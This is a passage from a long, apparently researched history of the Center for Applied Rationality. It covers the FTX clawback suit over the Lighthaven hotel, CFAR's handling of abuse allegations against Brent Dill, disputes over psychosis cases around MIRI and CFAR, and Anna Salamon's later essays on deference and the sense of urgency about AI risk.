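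The hotel cost $16.5 million. A company owned by Jaan Tallinn, a CFAR alumnus and co-founder of FLI, reportedly lent $20 million for the purchase and renovation. A property and loan of that size would account for most of the assets and liabilities on CFAR's balance sheet.

### FTX asks for its money back

One week after the purchase, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and it emerged that he had been misusing customers' money. On 13 May 2024 the bankrupt company sued in Delaware, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The defendants were CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, the company that owned the hotel, and FTX's charitable foundation.

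The claim was to recover a "fraudulent transfer". American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's managers demand back certain payments made in the two years before the collapse, for example if the company made them to cheat its creditors. The term refers to fraud by the payer, and the recipient may have known nothing about it.

FTX sought to recover nearly $5 million that it had paid in 2022. Habryka wrote that about $4 million of this was grants, and that Lightcone had spent almost all of the grant money on the work FTX wanted to support by the time FTX collapsed. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had provided during the purchase of the hotel. Habryka said that the deposit had never belonged to Lightcone, and that the company handling the sale still held it because the people at FTX who could have arranged its return had left. He had offered to settle for about $700,000, a large part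 of what Lightcone had left, but FTX's representatives had refused without proposing another figure.

Readers on the EA Forum pressed Habryka on why Lightcone had not returned the money, since another group of effective altruist charities had paid back an amount equal to everything it received from FTX in 2022. Habryka replied that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and that he would probably have returned the grants if he could. He had asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to do so, but Open Philanthropy declined and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing debts. He had also followed lawyers' advice to ignore some of FTX's letters, and had come to think this was a mistake.

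One reader pointed out that the charity had got some work done with the money, while FTX's creditors had got nothing. That is a strong argument for even an innocent recipient to repay something. It is harder to say how much, because the money would have to come from other donors who had meant to support LessWrong.

The Guardian reported that FTX money had helped to buy the hotel, but Habryka denied this. FTX's lawyers alleged that a good part of the grants had gone towards buying and renovating it. The two sides may have disagreed partly about what counts as paying for the hotel, since a grant that covers salaries frees other money for a building. Both sides also had a legal interest in their own version.

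CFAR was exposed to all this although FTX had mainly wanted to support Lightcone's work. FTX had addressed its communications to CFAR and did not distinguish between CFAR and the projects it sponsored. Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. was a separate nonprofit that Habryka had set up for future use. He said it had never done anything except receive $50 from him.

In June 2024 the parties agreed to give CFAR and Lightcone more time to respond to the claim, and both organisations survived it. By December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure was raising money as a separate registered charity and still running Lighthaven, though disruption from FTX had forced it to postpone a $1 million interest payment on the property. A member of CFAR's board described CFAR as Lightcone's former umbrella organisation, with some "lingering ties".

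### Whether the money made neutrality impossible

If most donors gave because of AI risk, it might seem that CFAR could never have been neutral about it. Staff who concluded that the danger was exaggerated would have had to tell CFAR's main donors. Even staff who tried to ignore the donors' views would have known which results were likely to please them.

CFAR's leaders held their views on AI before most of the money arrived. Salamon had been working on AI risk for eight years when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CFAR, so her worry about AI did not come from an offer of money. She probably looked for donors who shared that worry, and they supported CFAR for the same reason.

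Money may have mattered more in settling the disagreement between the founders. Galef and Smith wanted a cause-neutral organisation, and donors worried about AI had an obvious reason to prefer Salamon's version. Yet Open Philanthropy also funded Galef's next project, which began as Convergence and took no position on AI. Together with the grants for teenagers, this suggests some money was available for general work on reasoning, at least if it might greatly benefit the world. At least one individual donor had also offered to support a neutral CFAR.

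Nobody found out whether such donors could have supported a full staff. CFAR could have tried to find out by asking them for pledges before it changed its mission in 2016. A few years of funding, guaranteed regardless of what the staff came to believe about AI, would also have made it easier for the staff to change their minds. Open Philanthropy's two-year grants partly provided this, but it planned to judge the second grant by the careers CFAR had improved, and careers in AI risk were among those it most wanted to see.

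## 2018 to 2021: misconduct, mental health and the care of participants

Brent Dill began commenting on LessWrong in 2012 and moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley two years later. Between 2015 and 2017 he attended two CFAR workshops and helped at three other events as a volunteer or contractor. In September 2018 three posts appeared on the website Medium with allegations that he had repeatedly violated people's consent and done them lasting harm.

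Six months later, in a long review of its own conduct, CFAR wrote that it considered the allegations credible. It believed that Dill had routinely manipulated the people around him and had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. These were CFAR's conclusions, not a court's, and at least one person has publicly defended Dill. In *Brent Dill* (2026), Defender of the Basic called the picture of him as a monster a made-up story that nobody had bothered to check, and described his flaws as normal. CFAR did spend months on its review, but the review seems to have focused mainly on CFAR's own mistakes.

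### What the staff had noticed

Some CFAR staff were friends with Dill. By CFAR's account, he said he sought out these friendships to raise his social standing, and he told several people he eventually wanted to take "control of CFAR". They mostly heard this as an offer of help they did not want. Many of them, including some of his friends, found things he said or did manipulative. They kept him away from a number of events, but they had no policy and decided case by case. Nobody looked up his old writing online, where they might have learned that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

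People also did not pool what they knew about Dill. One former staff member later suspected that Dill had used them as a shield, perhaps without meaning to. He never behaved really badly in front of the staff member, and colleagues who had seen worse said nothing because they assumed the staff member already knew.

In 2017 CFAR let Dill assist at the European summer programme for high school students. He invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival, and he persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director to allow the invitation. Several other staff members stepped in, though the student had already decided not to go. The student does not believe the episode harmed them. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but let him keep attending other events, which it later called a mistake. The employee left in November 2018, partly because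 of this incident.

### A council that left out the allegations

In 2017 CFAR had appointed three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR staff member, to an Alumni Community Disputes Council, which heard complaints and advised CFAR on whom to exclude from its events. In January 2018 a former partner of Dill's brought allegations of abuse to the council. In April the council recommended against a ban, and CFAR's leaders, Tim Telleen-Lawton and Anna Salamon, followed the recommendation.

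They did so without learning from the council that anyone had alleged abuse, because the council had left the allegations out of its report to protect the complainant's privacy. The remaining general summary repeated Dill's usual account of himself almost word for word, and CFAR later wrote that it read like "a pro-Brent press release". Telleen-Lawton and Salamon thought they should have noticed. The council could probably have told them that a former partner alleged abuse without giving a name, although in a community this small even that might have identified the person.

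The council also had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners. A complaint about a private relationship is often one person's word against another's, and similar, independent accounts from several people are much harder to dismiss. CFAR had not made sure that the volunteers learned how experienced investigators handle such cases.

In one respect the council was worse than having no council, because people who heard about the complaint could reasonably assume that an impartial panel had investigated it and cleared Dill. He went to two of CFAR's after-workshop parties after the complaint.

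When the Medium posts appeared, the council emailed some people in the community about its investigation. CFAR found three things wrong with the email. The council had named the complainant, who had trusted it to be discreet. It had presented advice about access to CFAR's events as something closer to a verdict on Dill and on every accusation against him. It had also said that the posts contained nothing new, although two of the three were mostly information the council had never had.

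Two days after the email, CFAR banned Dill until a better process could revisit the recommendation, disbanded the council, and apologised to those involved and to its alumni. It said a provisional ban was a sensible precaution after any such allegation, proven or not. It also took the blame for giving the volunteers too little support and oversight.

### The review of March 2019

CFAR gave two main explanations for its failure. The staff had put a lot of effort into the workshops and curriculum but very little into vetting guests and volunteers, because they had not seen this as a central part of their job. A number of them also felt that Dill had manipulated them, for instance into ignoring their gut reactions to the way he talked, although they taught others to consult such reactions, in Murphyjitsu for example.

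CFAR therefore wanted procedures that would work even if somebody had manipulated the people following them, and it made it easier for staff to veto an invitation. The lesson was sensible but slightly awkward for an organisation that hoped to protect the world by improving how individuals think, because its own instructors had years of practice and worked together, yet had still needed a rule about whom to call.

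The staff knew of no serious harm, and certainly no sexual abuse, that had come from Dill's dealings with CFAR. But they would not have been surprised to learn of some, because many people told them they had met Dill at a CFAR event or had trusted him more because they saw him at one.

One reader complained that CFAR had seemed to reveal as little as it could get away with, and more only as public pressure grew. The review's lead author thought the review made CFAR look more to blame than it was. He said that he and Salamon had spent probably more than a hundred hours looking for ways they might be protecting CFAR's reputation. Another reader, who had urged CFAR's leaders to say more in 2018, agreed that the review was candid but thought that the six months it took invited suspicion. This reader argued that CFAR must have known in September about Dill's work as a volunteer, his friendships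 with staff and the incident at the summer programme, and that leaving these out had made its mistakes look milder than they were.

The first version of CFAR's 2019 progress report did not mention the case. CFAR then added a sentence saying it had reformed its policies on hiring, admissions and conduct. The same reader asked what had changed and suggested that someone outside CFAR check. This was a reasonable request, since CFAR's last attempt at an independent check had been the council.

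### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

A second argument, three years later, was about MIRI at least as much as CFAR. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor (2021) described working as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and becoming psychotic a few months after she left. She did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google. She enjoyed the conversations, made many of her friends there and did some of her best research.

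Taylor says that in early 2017 the leaders of both organisations came to expect human-level AI much sooner than they had before, and MIRI became very secretive. She says that managers told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on. Researchers were to go to an executive instead, who would put people with similar projects in touch. Such a rule can protect secrecy, because a researcher who talks freely about ordinary projects and declines to answer only when she is on a secret one reveals that she has one. One critic of the rule noted that it hid only who had a secret project, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build an AI. A colleague whose time at MIRI overlapped almost exactly with Taylor's remembered some secrecy, but did not remember anyone forbidding them to know roughly what others were doing.

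Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. People discouraged her, saying that open discussion among rationalists would make it arrive sooner and so make it more dangerous. She wrote that after more than a year of taking seriously the idea that a blog post could help destroy the world, it was hardly surprising that she came to believe she could destroy everything through subtle movements of her own mind.

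Several people also told her that humanity would have had no real chance without Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that MIRI might succeed because its staff were "actually trying" and others were not. She took on more and more responsibility, until solving alignment seemed to be her job alone. Her former colleague agreed that people at MIRI thought it was special, and said it would have been odd if they hadn't, because anyone who thought another group was more likely to succeed should have joined that group. The staff joked about each researcher's "bus factor", meaning how far the chance of success would fall if a bus hit them. Yudkowsky's was the highest, but they usually agreed that a couple of the other researchers had a higher combined bus factor than he did.

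Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. That autumn, after taking a psychedelic drug and then losing three nights' sleep, she became psychotic. She believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for several days she lay motionless for fear that moving would hurt someone. Friends looked after her at home for about a week. She then spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months afterwards.

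She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She also mentioned two suicides connected with a group that had broken away from the community. She acknowledged that many of these people had never worked for either organisation, which makes it hard to hold the organisations responsible.

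Two months later, a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), gave a fuller account of the causes. Taylor's job at MIRI involved thinking about AI strategy, including the small chance that somebody would build an AI that caused suffering on an enormous scale. She thought her delusion that she was creating hell was a natural extension of this work. One reader doubted that even 5% of the people who know about such scenarios come to fear that they will personally bring them about. That is probably right, and it means that something else must have contributed in her case, but these ideas may still be dangerous to a few people even if most can think about them safely.

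Taylor thought the main problem was being unable to talk about the frightening ideas, rather than the ideas themselves. She recalled Nate Soares, her boss, telling her that the pieces needed to build a human-level AI probably already existed, and encouraging her to work out how they fitted together. Soares replied that he had not meant to call this probable and had not expected either of them to come up with a working design. Even if she misunderstood him, the secrecy made this hard to correct, because she could not easily ask colleagues whether they had heard the same thing.

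The best example she could give of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health was that they referred her to Salamon for advice on coping with keeping secrets. She didn't go, because she doubted that Salamon would put her interests first.

### The argument about Michael Vassar

The most influential reply was a comment on Taylor's first post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. He thought Taylor had left out the most important fact, her connection with Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become one of its critics. Alexander wrote that Vassar and his circle believed people needed to "jailbreak" themselves from a corrupt and conformist society through difficult conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelic drugs. He said this had made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and had driven some of them into psychosis. He thought most and perhaps all of the people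 Taylor described had been involved with either Vassar's circle or the breakaway group. He admitted that he did not have hard evidence for all of this, and said that he liked Vassar and did not think he was doing it on purpose.

Vassar disagreed, and after the two talked, Alexander added a correction to his comment. They now agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community's social network, and that Vassar had influenced some people in that part but might not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that other people had spread ideas that began with Vassar, and Vassar still denied it.

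By then the original version had already influenced readers. Taylor reported in *Occupational Infohazards* that her post had received more than 200 points from readers' votes before Alexander's comment. By December the post had fallen to 61 points, and the comment had 382.

Taylor replied that she had tried psychedelics and noticed harmful behaviour around her before she talked much with Vassar, and that it was a relief to discuss the behaviour with him. At least two former MIRI employees who had little to do with Vassar or the breakaway group had also become psychotic. Two other people who had been psychotic, and who knew Vassar well, said that he was not the main cause. He had encouraged one of them to take fewer drugs, and had recommended psychedelics to the other, who refused. A third person named a fixation on Vassar as a trigger, but had hardly ever spoken to him. When Taylor fell ill,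 Vassar wrote to a friend, "We really don't want this happening so frequently", which suggests that he did not regard her psychosis as a success.

During her illness, Vassar suggested in a short conversation that she take a medication to help her sleep. She believes it made the psychosis worse, though she considered his suggestion a reasonable guess at the time. She thought that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her illness than Vassar had, and that the circumstances mattered more than any of the three men.

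Taylor also pointed out a tension in Alexander's position. He thought her worry that people could plant harmful processes in each other's minds was a sign of illness, but he also said that Vassar's conversation could help make people psychotic, even at second hand. She argued that if talk can do that, the worry deserves investigation, and if it can't, the case against Vassar fails. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". To resolve the tension, someone else suggested that nearly everyone has little power to do this and a very few people have a great deal. That is consistent, but nobody had a way to measure such power.

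Stories about Vassar also changed as people repeated them. *The Speed of Rumor* (2022) recounts a conversation about Vassar and psychedelics. The writer had to point out that Vassar had encouraged them to take only ordinary doses. The other person then remembered that somebody who became psychotic had reported taking high doses, but had not said that Vassar encouraged it.

### What other staff remembered

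Taylor had written her first post in response to Zoe Curzi's account of her time at Leverage Research. Leverage, led by Geoff Anders, combined intensive work on its members' psychology with a plan to save the world. Taylor thought most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She thought Leverage had done better in one way, because its members could talk fairly openly about strange experiences, whereas people around MIRI and CFAR called her crazy for mentioning them.

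Salamon at first commented that the post spoke for her. This frustrated two of her colleagues, who asked her to say plainly that Leverage had been much worse. They pointed out that, as far as they knew, no leader of MIRI or CFAR had ever slept with a subordinate, and that CFAR had not asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Salamon agreed with both points. The closest parallel between Leverage and CFAR was "debugging", in which one person helps another work through psychological problems. By Curzi's account, people at Leverage mostly did this to those below them. One of Salamon's colleagues thought that at CFAR it had been voluntary and fairly mutual, and had gone wrong for about three staff members.

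Salamon thought this was too kind to CFAR. More people had suffered than he realised, and some had suffered worse, especially in the early years. She mentioned a peripheral staff member who had left CFAR for a mental institution, in part because of stress at work and plausibly because of how CFAR handled debugging and trial periods. The person also had an existing condition they had not disclosed. Salamon guessed that the harm per person among CFAR's early staff was about a tenth of that in the worst parts of Leverage. Most of CFAR's staff, particularly in later years, had experienced little or no such harm.

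A former CFAR employee writing under a pseudonym described compulsory Circling, heavy use of debugging by senior people and growing contempt for outsiders. Someone who had run the ordinary workshops for about two years responded point by point. He confirmed that Circling had become part of the job. The older staff had slowly learned to trust each other in their group, and when new employees joined it, he boycotted Circling for several months until his managers told him he had to come back. He said he had never felt cut off from friends and family, and knew of nobody he had worked closely with who had become psychotic. Other parts of the account sounded to him like tabloid stories. But he said that he had held a fairly secure position and was rather oblivious socially, so a junior colleague might well have had a worse time.

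Much of the disagreement may stem from which people someone worked with, and when. The same man thought that anyone could spend a hundred hours with Julia Galef or Dan Keys and have a good time. He would want to be sure that people had plenty of support before they spent that long with Salamon, Michael Smith or Pete Michaud, who ran CFAR for part of this period, because he thought those three had much stronger effects on people, both good and bad.

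Salamon accepted some of this in 2025, writing in the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that she had harmed people by trying to talk to parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. Most of them were people who badly wanted to matter to AI safety, rather than guests at ordinary workshops, and some felt that their lives would be worthless if they lost their place at CFAR or MIRI. They could not easily leave a painful job, or a conversation with someone who might hire them. This harm was a consequence of recruiting for a cause on which everyone's survival seemed to depend, and it mostly affected the recruits who cared most.

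### Two episodes among about 1,800 people

In the same discussion, a reader complained that rationalists seemed strangely uninterested in why their activities so often led to psychosis. Salamon replied that she had spent around 200 hours on the question. She said that about 1,800 people had attended a CFAR event of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during the event or shortly after it. She also knew of one person who had such an episode after committing to attend a workshop and cancelled before it began.

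Of the two people who fell ill around a workshop, the first, in CFAR's early years, had had a milder episode a couple of years earlier after reading Yudkowsky's Sequences. The second, in about 2018, may have had one before, in a stressful period. During the exercise in which people test their inhibitions, this person tried another guest's cannabis without the staff knowing, and that seemed to set off the later episode.

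Two in 1,800 is 0.11%, or one in 900. If Salamon was counting attendances, and the number of individuals was closer to the 1,317 alumni on CFAR's website, the rate rises to 0.15%. With so few cases, chance strongly affects either figure. By the usual calculation, two cases among 1,800 people are compatible with a true risk between about one in 7,400 and one in 250.

The rate sounds low because it covers only a short time. Suppose that "shortly after" means within two weeks of the start of the workshop, and that people wait an average of 60 days between accepting a place and arriving. The same 1,800 people would then have spent about 108,000 days waiting, during which there was one episode, and 25,200 days at or just after a workshop, during which there were two. The daily risk would be more than eight times as high around the workshop as during the wait.

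That is less alarming than it looks, because it could have happened by chance. The workshop period makes up 14 of the 74 days, so if workshops had no effect, each of the three episodes would have had a 19% chance of falling in it. At least two of the three would fall there about 9% of the time. If people waited only two weeks on average, the daily risk would be just twice as high around the workshop, and chance would produce a result like this half the time. The staff were also far more likely to notice an episode in the next room than one in another city, which they would hear about only if someone told them.

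Salamon's figures therefore cannot show either that workshops cause psychosis or that they are safe. The count leaves out participants who fell ill months later or never told CFAR they had been ill, as well as staff, such as the one who went from CFAR to a mental institution. A proper trial would be impractically large. If the risk over some period were 0.05% without a workshop and 0.1% with one, CFAR would need about 47,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be about 26 times the number of people CFAR had ever taught.

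It is also hard to say whether the wider community has an unusual amount of psychosis. In the argument over Taylor's first post, one reader compared the community's mental health with that of graduate students at top universities, and said that 30 to 40% of those students had diagnosed depression or anxiety. Another reader found that the studies had mostly used questionnaires, which pick up about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do. Depression and anxiety are also far more common than psychosis, so the comparison is little help in judging the episodes that had alarmed people.

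Salamon and her critic continued the discussion in *Adele Lopez's Shortform*. Several people thought selection explained a good deal, since people ready to abandon their religion or believe the world may soon end are probably less stable than average to begin with. Lopez accepted this but replied that something still triggers each episode, that the trigger often seemed to involve rationalist ideas, and that a community that knows it attracts vulnerable people should be more careful. Salamon thought many of the worst cases had happened on the fringes, in group houses where most people had no job, and that people there were experimenting with drugs and odd practices more than with CFAR's techniques.

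For some years she had tried to keep track of such cases across the community and find help for people who needed it, though her main concern was always AI risk. She mostly stopped in about 2018, soon after the cluster of 2017. The community had grown too large for her to follow, she had less energy to spare, Vassar seemed to have turned against her, and some effective altruists were criticising her and CFAR over Dill. She still felt responsible for people at CFAR's events and just afterwards. She had known more about these cases than anyone else, and nobody clearly took over the wider task.

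CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend its workshops, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first, and it tells everyone not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs. The advice makes sense whether or not workshops cause psychosis. Both people in Salamon's count had earlier warning signs. Staying home might have prevented their illness if the workshop triggered it, and would otherwise have kept them closer to their families and doctors when they fell ill.

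## 2020 to 2022: why Salamon stopped the workshops

Salamon published her first long criticism of CFAR's methods on 16 January 2020, about two months before the pandemic made residential workshops impossible. She did not yet want to stop the workshops. The staff were already testing new classes to address the problems she described, and she expected them to spend much of the year on this.

Once the workshops had to stop, the staff considered online classes, mentoring by video call and helping other organisations, but had not settled on anything, according to an answer to the EA Forum question *How is it going with CFAR*. Ordinary workshops were still rare in 2022 because MIRI no longer needed the recruits and CFAR had changed how it decided what to do, not because of the pandemic. A "telos committee" now funded projects whose proposers really cared about them, even if colleagues didn't see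 the point. Hardly anyone cared enough about the ordinary workshops to run them, so they lapsed. Salamon said she was glad people had been able to attend them but did not quite have the stomach to run more.

During the pause, Salamon and a few others still held small experimental workshops, and in autumn 2022 CFAR ran four workshops near Prague, each an updated version of the old one. *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* presented the Prague workshops as a return after nearly three years. A colleague had suggested a Prague workshop, and Salamon had said only that she might fly in to help.

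Salamon later described having "something of an existential crisis in 2020" in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. She had come to distrust efforts to get large numbers of people to line up behind the same story, which she compared to the strategy of the US Democratic Party, and thought that her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had involved too much of this. Michael Vassar contributed a good deal to her change of mind. She tried to explain the change in several essays, but was not satisfied with the two that dealt with it most directly.

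### Learning not to see

Some months into a job as a mathematics tutor, Salamon realised that she had been training her students to act as if she made sense. She found it rewarding to see their signs of confusion disappear, and without noticing, she had learned to make this happen even when they were still confused.

Salamon's *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) calls this a reality-masking puzzle, a problem that people get better at by hiding part of the world from themselves. A child whittling a stick is working on a reality-revealing puzzle, because the child learns about wood and knives. The child may also be learning how not to notice that the carving is bad.

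Salamon thought that CFAR's staff had been working on both kinds. They wanted to help people think about AI risk, and some sensible habits got in the way. CFAR taught guests to question their distaste for certain people and ideas, and encouraged them to make their goals more consistent. In its goal factoring class, CFAR used to teach people studying for an exam to name the result they wanted, rather than say they were studying because they were students. This can help someone leave a career they drifted into, but it can also weaken whatever would have stopped them from giving their whole life to one bad idea.

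Better judgment and less suspicion can look the same. Suppose a guest will hear ten strange claims that are true and ten that are false, and would normally accept three of the true ones and one of the false ones. After a workshop that improves their judgment, they might accept eight true claims and still only one false one, while after a workshop that merely makes them less suspicious, they might accept eight true claims and six false ones. Staff who believed AI was dangerous and mainly watched whether guests came to agree would have been equally pleased with both results.

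Salamon's examples confused one reader, since learning not to dismiss an idea just because it sounds absurd seems worth working on. Salamon answered that it depends on what is learning to manipulate what. Someone who learns how wood behaves sees more of the world, but they see less if a teacher, or some part of their own mind, is learning to bypass their doubts. She admitted that she was not very happy with this distinction. It is also hard to apply to oneself. For example, a tutor who has learned to hide her students' confusion no longer sees the evidence that she is doing it.

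Salamon guessed that the amount of this at CFAR was "strategically significant" but not "utterly overwhelming". She also worried about what happened to people who did come to believe that AI might transform or end the world. She had talked with a few hundred of them over twelve years, and thought the change was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. If someone was taught to be honest because God wants them to be, they need another reason when they stop believing in God. Similarly, some people who came to believe this about AI asked whether honesty still mattered when the stakes were so high, or decided that somebody at MIRI must know better than they did what to do with their careers.

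### "People here work on AI risk"

Salamon's next attempt was *Narrative Syncing* (2022), named after her term for sentences whose main purpose is to get a group to think or talk about something in the same way. For example, a child who announces that the sand is lava is setting the rules of a game, not making a mistake about sand.

Suppose an instructor tells a new guest over dinner, "People here work on AI risk." The guest could take this as a factual claim and check it by counting. If only nine of the 25 guests work on AI risk, the instructor was wrong, and the guest can casually say so. The guest could also take it as a norm, meaning that working on AI risk earns respect in this house. Pointing out that the figure is nine in 25 would then seem rude, or like a failure to understand the instructor. Finally, the guest could take it as an invitation to join in, and a natural answer would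 be to ask how, or to decline politely. The instructor may not know which of these they meant. If the other 16 guests feel out of place and don't come back, the claim will have become true by the next reunion.

Salamon objected only to such sentences when people mistake them for information. She accepted others, since a group has to agree somehow that the seminar is at three on Wednesdays. When the mistake happens, listeners change their beliefs because of a statement that was never meant as evidence, and anyone who sees things differently learns to keep quiet. In the comments on *Narrative Syncing* she suggested looking for pressure not to disagree, and asking whether it comes from a fear of spoiling what the group is doing together. For example, an employee who says a start-up will fail threatens the story that everybody there is working by, whereas one who calls its logo ugly may just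 hurt a colleague's feelings.

Her main example was "Alec", a composite of several guests at AIRCS, who asks which careers would help with AI risk. In one version, Salamon tells him that she isn't sure, names some groups that are hiring and recommends that he develop his own view. Alec is upset and wonders why he came. In another, she tells him to study machine learning and apply to safety organisations. He is content, but she feels "vaguely dirty". She concluded that he had really been asking which careers would make her and her colleagues treat him as one of them. In a third version, she says openly that the group tries not to have an approved answer. She offers to share her own views and, if he develops a research idea, to help him look for funding.

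Several readers thought that Alec just wanted advice. One compared him to someone learning to cook who asks how much salt to add. "I don't know" sounds like a refusal to help, whereas "nobody can tell you in advance, so add a little and taste it" is useful. The same reader would have felt insulted to be told they wanted a group's approval. Salamon's third answer was also more helpful, so Alec would be happier with it whether he wanted advice or approval, and his reaction would not show which. She conceded that the example was not persuasive on its own. She has since written that the term describes such behaviour from the outside and misses the sincere hope people may be expressing.

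Salamon acknowledged in the essay, though, that she helped decide who belonged, whatever Alec wanted. A guest could not easily separate her opinion about careers from her opinion about him.

### What the staff could see

By mid-2022 Salamon thought that CFAR had made less progress than she might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with problems such as AI risk. She offered an explanation in *Comment reply* (2022), a long answer to a reader's question. She called it "personal guesswork" and focused on her own part in what went wrong.

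An instructor knows by the end of an hour whether students liked a class. Finding out whether it helped any of them solve a real problem takes far longer, impresses nobody, and may produce an unwelcome answer. Instructors who skip this check can produce more classes, and more exciting ones, so they get more attention even if nobody decides that checking is unnecessary. Salamon had hoped that the guests' own goals would provide a check, but someone who wants a better career or wants to speak well in public can often make progress by impressing people, without understanding anything better.

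Salamon had also hoped that fear of extinction would make the staff insist on techniques that worked. Instead, it made them care about results they could see quickly, such as whether a technique made people consider a career in AI safety or seem likely to defer to MIRI. They seldom learned whether a technique had improved anyone's research.

Her clearest example is internal double crux, a technique she developed in which a person argues both sides of a question with themselves. One side is what they believe when they reason in words, and the other is what they actually expect to happen. She based it partly on what mathematicians do when they have checked a proof but still cannot see why the theorem is true. She took many people through a roughly ninety-minute version on whether AI risk was real, and gave the technique a prominent place at AIRCS and the summer programme. By her own account,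 an important reason for giving it that place was that it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

Salamon came to suspect that the more articulate side of a person often won even when it was wrong. She had used the technique with a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. Afterwards he was no longer very worried about the burnout and went back to the work, but about a year later he burnt out badly again.

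Bob might have gone back anyway, and a few stories like his cannot show how often the technique misled people. If the danger from AI is real, a good way of reconciling one's beliefs should often make people more worried about it, so the fact that the technique did this is not suspicious in itself. Salamon's admission about her motives is better evidence. She would have had the same reason to keep the technique whether it helped people see the truth or only helped them talk themselves into a belief, so she could not tell from its success at AIRCS which it was doing.

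Her wish to persuade also affected how she behaved at AIRCS. MIRI's research was secret, so she wanted guests to judge MIRI by how well the staff seemed to think. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She often withheld her own opinions on alignment if they would probably look foolish, or if they contradicted MIRI's views and seemed likely to be wrong. AIRCS included some classes partly to make the staff look competent. Job candidates hid their doubts for much the same reason, as Arthur had done, so staff and guests were each reacting partly to a performance.

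Some of the work with MIRI's researchers did show the staff whether a technique was useful. One such technique was Focusing, in which people attend to a vague sense that something is wrong until they find words for it. In the comments on *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon recalls that the functional programmer Edward Kmett tried a class that applied Focusing to research and made a small breakthrough on something he had been stuck on. A single case is weak evidence, but Salamon wished CFAR had collected more evidence like it.

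### An emergency of unknown length

In July 2022, Salamon wrote about the sense of emergency that had driven much of this in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* People had told her they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She argued that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do about it.

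The first point is partly arithmetic. Suppose one person works on AI safety for 80 hours a week, burns out after eighteen months and cannot work again, while another works 50 hours a week and keeps going. After eighteen months the first has done 6,240 hours and the second 3,900. The second catches up about 29 months from the start. Salamon would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period came either in a couple of years or in more than thirty, so she could not say which person had chosen better.

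She relied more on the second point. Someone working overtime to pay the mortgage and keep their home knows exactly what the extra work is for. Nobody had a comparably good plan for making AI safe, and when people do not know what will be needed, broad knowledge, good health and trusted friends are likely to be more useful than another few hundred hours on a doubtful project. She had seen effective altruists wear themselves out on fairly arbitrary machine learning internships, and many people had told her that effective altruism or AI safety had left them unable to have serious hobbies.

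This argument is weaker for people who have a good plan, as Salamon partly conceded, and people could use it to justify almost any use of their time as preparation. Her answer was to look at how people live. If fear of AI has made someone braver, more curious and better at looking after themselves, it has probably woken them up. People who live on stimulants in a squalid house and have no energy for anything new are wearing themselves out. A later reviewer of the essay admitted finding emergencies attractive because they remove the need to choose.

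### From urgency to deference

These essays, along with what Salamon has written since, suggest how people who valued independent thought could have ended up discouraging it. Fear had narrowed her interest to guests who seemed useful against AI risk. Other members of the community could see whom the leaders admired and came to admire the same people. A newcomer who wanted to belong, and who had just learned that the world might end, then had two good reasons to adopt the opinions of the people at the centre of the community.

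Salamon is the main source for most of this, and she was looking back on work she had come to regret. She thinks the community around the blog Overcoming Bias between 2007 and 2011 had broader interests and was less of a "school of thought". That fits her account, but people often remember a small group they had recently joined as freer than the institution they later ran.

*Dangers of deference*, a post by another LessWrong user (TsviBT, 2023), describes three problems with deferring. People who adopt an opinion without learning the reasons behind it cannot tell when new evidence should change it. People who plan to defer anyway have less reason to find things out. And listeners count the same evidence several times when they hear it from people who deferred to the same source. Suppose a guest thinks a claim about AI is equally likely to be true or false, and five instructors, each right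 70% of the time on such questions, all say it is true. The guest should now be about 99% sure if the instructors worked it out independently, but only 70% sure if four of them took it from the fifth.

TsviBT also warned that people may copy an opinion someone is only performing. Salamon had done something close to this at AIRCS, where she was most willing to give opinions when she could defend what she took to be Yudkowsky's view or the correct one. A guest who had read Yudkowsky and then listened to her might have thought the two had reached the same conclusion independently, when she was passing on his.

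In October 2025, someone whom CFAR had helped used the same essay to criticise CFAR. The commenter wrote that CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not done nearly enough to treat newcomers as "authors of the group narrative". Newcomers could join the group's story about itself but had too little say in it. The commenter thought this had often damaged people's thinking, and that CFAR had kept treating the symptoms. If so, telling newcomers to think for themselves would not have been enough, and CFAR would also have had to let their doubts change its aims.

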